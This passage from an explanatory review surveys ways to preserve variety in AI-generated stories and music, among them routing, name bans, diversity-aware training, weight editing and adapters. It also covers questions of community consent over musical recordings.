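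On the requests set aside for testing, the best single model had a coverage of 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request would have reached 33.0%. The researchers trained a small program, called a router, to predict the best model from the request alone. Its choices reached 26.3%, just over a quarter of the possible gain.

That gain came from better answers rather than more varied ones. The best single model, a very small version of OLMo 2, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 2.9. The router gave only 38.1 distinct answers, but their average quality was 3.5. It also took two to three times as long, because it often chose larger models.

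Such a router sends identical requests to the same model, so it would do little to vary results between users. A service could instead spread identical requests across several models. This might work for music, since the three generators that Keating and colleagues tested had different defaults. However, some users would get a model that was worse for their request.

### When one default replaces another

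A developer can also forbid the most common choices. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tests this on 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. The researchers told each model not to use its own 20 most frequent names, then measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name. They separated names that were common originally from those that became common later.

| Method | Two characters share an old favourite | Two characters share another name | Real first names, English stories |
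|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Counting names as they appear | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban cut total repetition by more than three-quarters, but new favourites partly replaced the old ones. Gemma 3's favourite changed from Tiber to Hemlock. Llama 3.3 had seldom named its characters before the ban. Afterwards it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its names became more repetitive. Many of the replacement names were invented. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect.

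The method in the last row, speculative naming, keeps a running count. The model writes the story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. One version weights each set by

weight = stated probability × exp(−λs)

Here s measures how often the names have already appeared, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a set with the name Elara has a stated probability of 0.6 and an s of 0.2, while a set with a new name has a probability of 0.4 and an s of 0. If λ is 10, the weights are 0.08 and 0.4, so the program picks the new name 83% of the time. The strict version in the table rejects any set containing a name with a share of 2% or more, unless no other set is available.

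Placeholders and candidate lists alone reduced repetition by 89%, and adding the strict count brought the reduction to 95%. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing. In a small blind comparison, three readers, including the paper's first author, showed no significant preference between these stories and the ordinary ones.

Because the count depends on other stories, a provider that kept a single count across all its users could directly influence collective diversity. But names are unusually easy to replace. A story usually works as well with Ruth as with Elara, whereas a similar limit on musical metres would prevent most people who wanted 4/4 from using it. Changing the names also did little to make the plots more varied. With the milder version, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013.

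### Keeping variety through training

Springer and colleagues propose changing the training so that the model keeps more of its variety. Fine-tuning on chosen examples can teach a model how to write a good story, but also that stories tend to take place in lighthouses. To separate these lessons, the researchers describe an answer y to a request t as the result of a plan z:

p(y | t) = Σ R(z | t) × Q(y | t, z)

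Annotation-anchored training treats the probability of a text as a sum over all the plans the model could follow, such as a story set in Baghdad. Each term multiplies R, the probability of the plan, by Q, the probability of the text given that plan. The method takes R from pretraining, when the model learns from a broad collection of text, and Q from post-training.

During pretraining, the model learns from passages that another language model has labelled with their topic, setting, characters and other features. It learns to write these labels before the text. The fine-tuning examples also have labels, but fine-tuning gives almost no weight to the model's mistakes in predicting them, so how the model chooses labels should change little. When someone makes a request, the model first writes labels and then an answer that fits them, and the user sees only the answer.

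The researchers measured variety in stories by features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. The largest model scored 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which closed about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%.

Some of the extra variety was awkward writing. One sample story mentions a crime wave and a decline in the medical field, then adds that "humans became less relatable to one another". The largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters. None of the models went through preference training, which removed much of the variety in one line of OLMo models. Adding labels only during fine-tuning gave little benefit, so developers would have to repeat the expensive pretraining stage.

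Some music generators already write a plan before the sound, and such labels would fit naturally in that plan. A developer could fine-tune the sound while keeping the range of keys and metres the model had before. However, a tradition that was almost absent from the original data would also stay almost absent from the output.

Preference training can directly reward rarity as well as quality. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes one such method, Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a program scores them. Training then favours a rare answer with a high score over a common answer with a low one.

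Suppose a model writes eight stories, six of them set in lighthouses. A good story about an orchard would be a strong candidate for the preferred answer, and a weak lighthouse story for the rejected one. A rare but unreadable story would score too low to be preferred. If the process were repeated with new stories, the orchard would lose its advantage once it became common, whereas a fixed ban does nothing about the favourites that replace the banned ones. The method's weakness is its reliance on the scoring program, because if the program rates an unfamiliar rhythm as a mistake, that rhythm will never count as both good and rare.

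Other methods train a model to offer several kinds of answer on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a form of reinforcement learning in which explicit markers specify which kind the model should produce. *PRISM* (2026) aims for similar control and reports that its method preserved variety during later training on mathematics and programming. Markers might let a user return to a kind of answer they liked, but no marker would correspond to Cantonese opera unless someone had trained it on examples of Cantonese opera.

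### Editing the weights

Someone who has a copy of a model can also change the numbers inside it, called weights, without further training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) did this using pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it. They then slightly enlarged the weights that ranked highly for the creative prompts but not for the others.

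The researchers tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by asking for ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Before the weights were edited, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and *galaxy*, *quasar* and *xylophone* were common in all three model families. Editing the weights reduced that share by 10.2 percentage points. This may overstate the reduction a user could expect, because the researchers used the same test to choose the best settings for each model.

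The effect on longer answers was smaller. One model's suggestions for using everyday objects became 2.4% less similar, and its ideas for game-show challenges became 5.5% less similar. Across 720 human raters in this and a competing experiment, the edited models' suggestions scored higher for originality and surprise but lower for usefulness.

The models also lost some factual knowledge. Their accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to spare the weights that seemed important for factual questions, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. The same weights may serve both purposes, or the estimates of importance may be inaccurate.

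*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a post-trained model to their earlier state. On open-ended questions, this produced the most varied answers of the methods compared, and a high share of them were valid. The advantage remained when the researchers added verbalized sampling, which suggests that prompt changes and weight changes can work together.

### Matching a human level of variety

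More variety is not always better, so a developer may want to match the variety in people's work, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey answers. In their test on computer programs, they measured similarity by counting the changes needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning, the models' programs were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as alike as human ones. Afterwards, this ratio was closer to 1 for all four models, whether it had started above or below.

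Their mathematical result explains why. If C is the chance that two answers match, then

|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

KL divergence measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect model would. If it is 0.01, the model's chance of repeating an answer can differ from people's by at most 0.1. A model that predicts human answers very well therefore cannot be much more or less repetitive than people.

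This measure can miss the loss of a minority style. Suppose 98% of human songs are in 4/4 and 2% are in 7/8, while a model writes only in 4/4. Two randomly chosen human songs share a metre 96.1% of the time, and two of the model's songs always do. The ratio is 1.04, well within the 10% margin that the models reached on the surveys, even though the model never writes in 7/8. A developer who wants to preserve 7/8 has to set a target for its share as well as for overall variety.

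### Adapting a model to one tradition

Fine-tuning a model on examples of one style can bring its writing much closer to that style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models wrote short passages imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models were given only instructions and examples in a prompt, expert judges preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages 62% of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI passages in both cases.

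The human competitors were also imitating the authors, so the result doesn't mean that AI writes like the authors themselves. Many musical traditions also have far less material available in digital form than an author's complete works.

Music researchers have tried to adapt models with less data. In *Transfer Learning for Underrepresented Music Generation*, Doosti and Guzdial (2023) adapted Google's MusicVAE, an older model that writes notes, to a small collection of Iranian folk music, which they chose because it was unlike what the model had learned. Their method recombined parts of what the model already knew, and they found that it adapted the model efficiently. However, they mainly measured how accurately the model could reproduce a given piece, which is easier than composing a new one in the same style.

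*Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (2025) uses adapters, small additions to a large model whose original weights stay fixed. One common design adds two narrow blocks of weights, 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000, to a block of 1,000 × 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers tested adapters on Hindustani classical and Turkish makam music, and found that choosing the best size and design means balancing quality against the computing power required.

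Training with adapters takes less computation but still requires good recordings. Training on a small collection can make a model more repetitive, as happened to one model in the survey experiments. With a few hundred pieces of music, a model might also learn to copy individual pieces. An adapter also can't add quarter-tones if the underlying model has no way to write them.

### Who controls the recordings

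Training on recordings from a musical tradition could improve how well a model handles it, but the people the recordings belong to may not want them used that way. *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025) reports that many Irish traditional musicians reacted badly to AI tools that generate tunes from their repertoire. Many see themselves as keepers of the tradition and care about where a tune comes from, even when nobody knows who wrote it. The paper's system makes variations of one specific tune, so the source and any known composer stay visible.

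Copyright covers only part of this concern. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) explains that separate rights cover a composition and a recording of it. The paper proposes that rights holders set conditions for particular uses, such as borrowing a melody or a beat, and that the system check each request against those conditions. A composer could then allow a melody in teaching material but not in advertisements. This works best when the request refers to an identifiable song, and is harder to apply to a request for "an Irish reel" or to a tune that a whole community regards as its own.

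Some Indigenous communities claim data sovereignty, a broader right to decide how others use their cultural data. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of AI auditing with educators in Hawai'i, warns that digitising such material without community control can let companies train AI on it and give nothing back. It also notes that outsiders may miss harms because they lack the cultural knowledge to recognise them. Mehta and colleagues call for musicians and their communities to be credited and asked for consent, and for systems that represent a culture without reducing it to stereotypes.

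Professional musicians have made related demands. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published a joint letter in June 2026 that objected to including musicians by default. The organisations asked for meaningful consent, payment and openness about how companies use music.

Adapters might give communities some practical control. An adapter can be a separate file, so a community could keep it and decide who may use it, such as its own musicians and students. Controlling use would be harder once a company had mixed the recordings into a general model, although nobody can reliably recall an adapter after others have copied it. A community may also refuse to take part at all. The generator will then continue to handle its music poorly, and a label telling users so would be more honest than an imitation.

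### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on quality | Main cost | Who must act | Helps with a named style? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Can fall sharply | Almost none | User or provider | No |
| Several answers at once | Later answers tend to be worse | Longer output | User or provider | Only if the model already knows it |
| Routing | Improved in the test | Two to three times as slow | Provider with several models | Only if one of the models knows it |
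| Counting names | No clear change | 3.3 times the tokens | Provider | No |
| Annotation-anchored training | Similar test scores | New pretraining | Developer | Only if the original data contain it |
| Editing weights | Less useful and less accurate | Finding good settings | Anyone with the weights | No |
| Fine-tuning on human work | Depends on the examples | Often thousands of examples | Developer with suitable data | Yes, if the examples include it |
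| Adapter for one tradition | Depends on the recordings | Recordings and some training | Community and developer | Yes |

The easiest remedies mostly add variation, but preserving a particular style takes suitable data and the cooperation of its owners. Most of the evidence comes from text, and no known study has measured how any of these methods changes the range of keys and metres in a music generator's output.

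Added variation can override a request for 7/8 time, just as the old default did. A safer system would keep what the user specified and vary only the rest. A provider could do this by combining the two kinds of remedy, using an adapter for the tradition the musician names and more varied choices for the remaining features.
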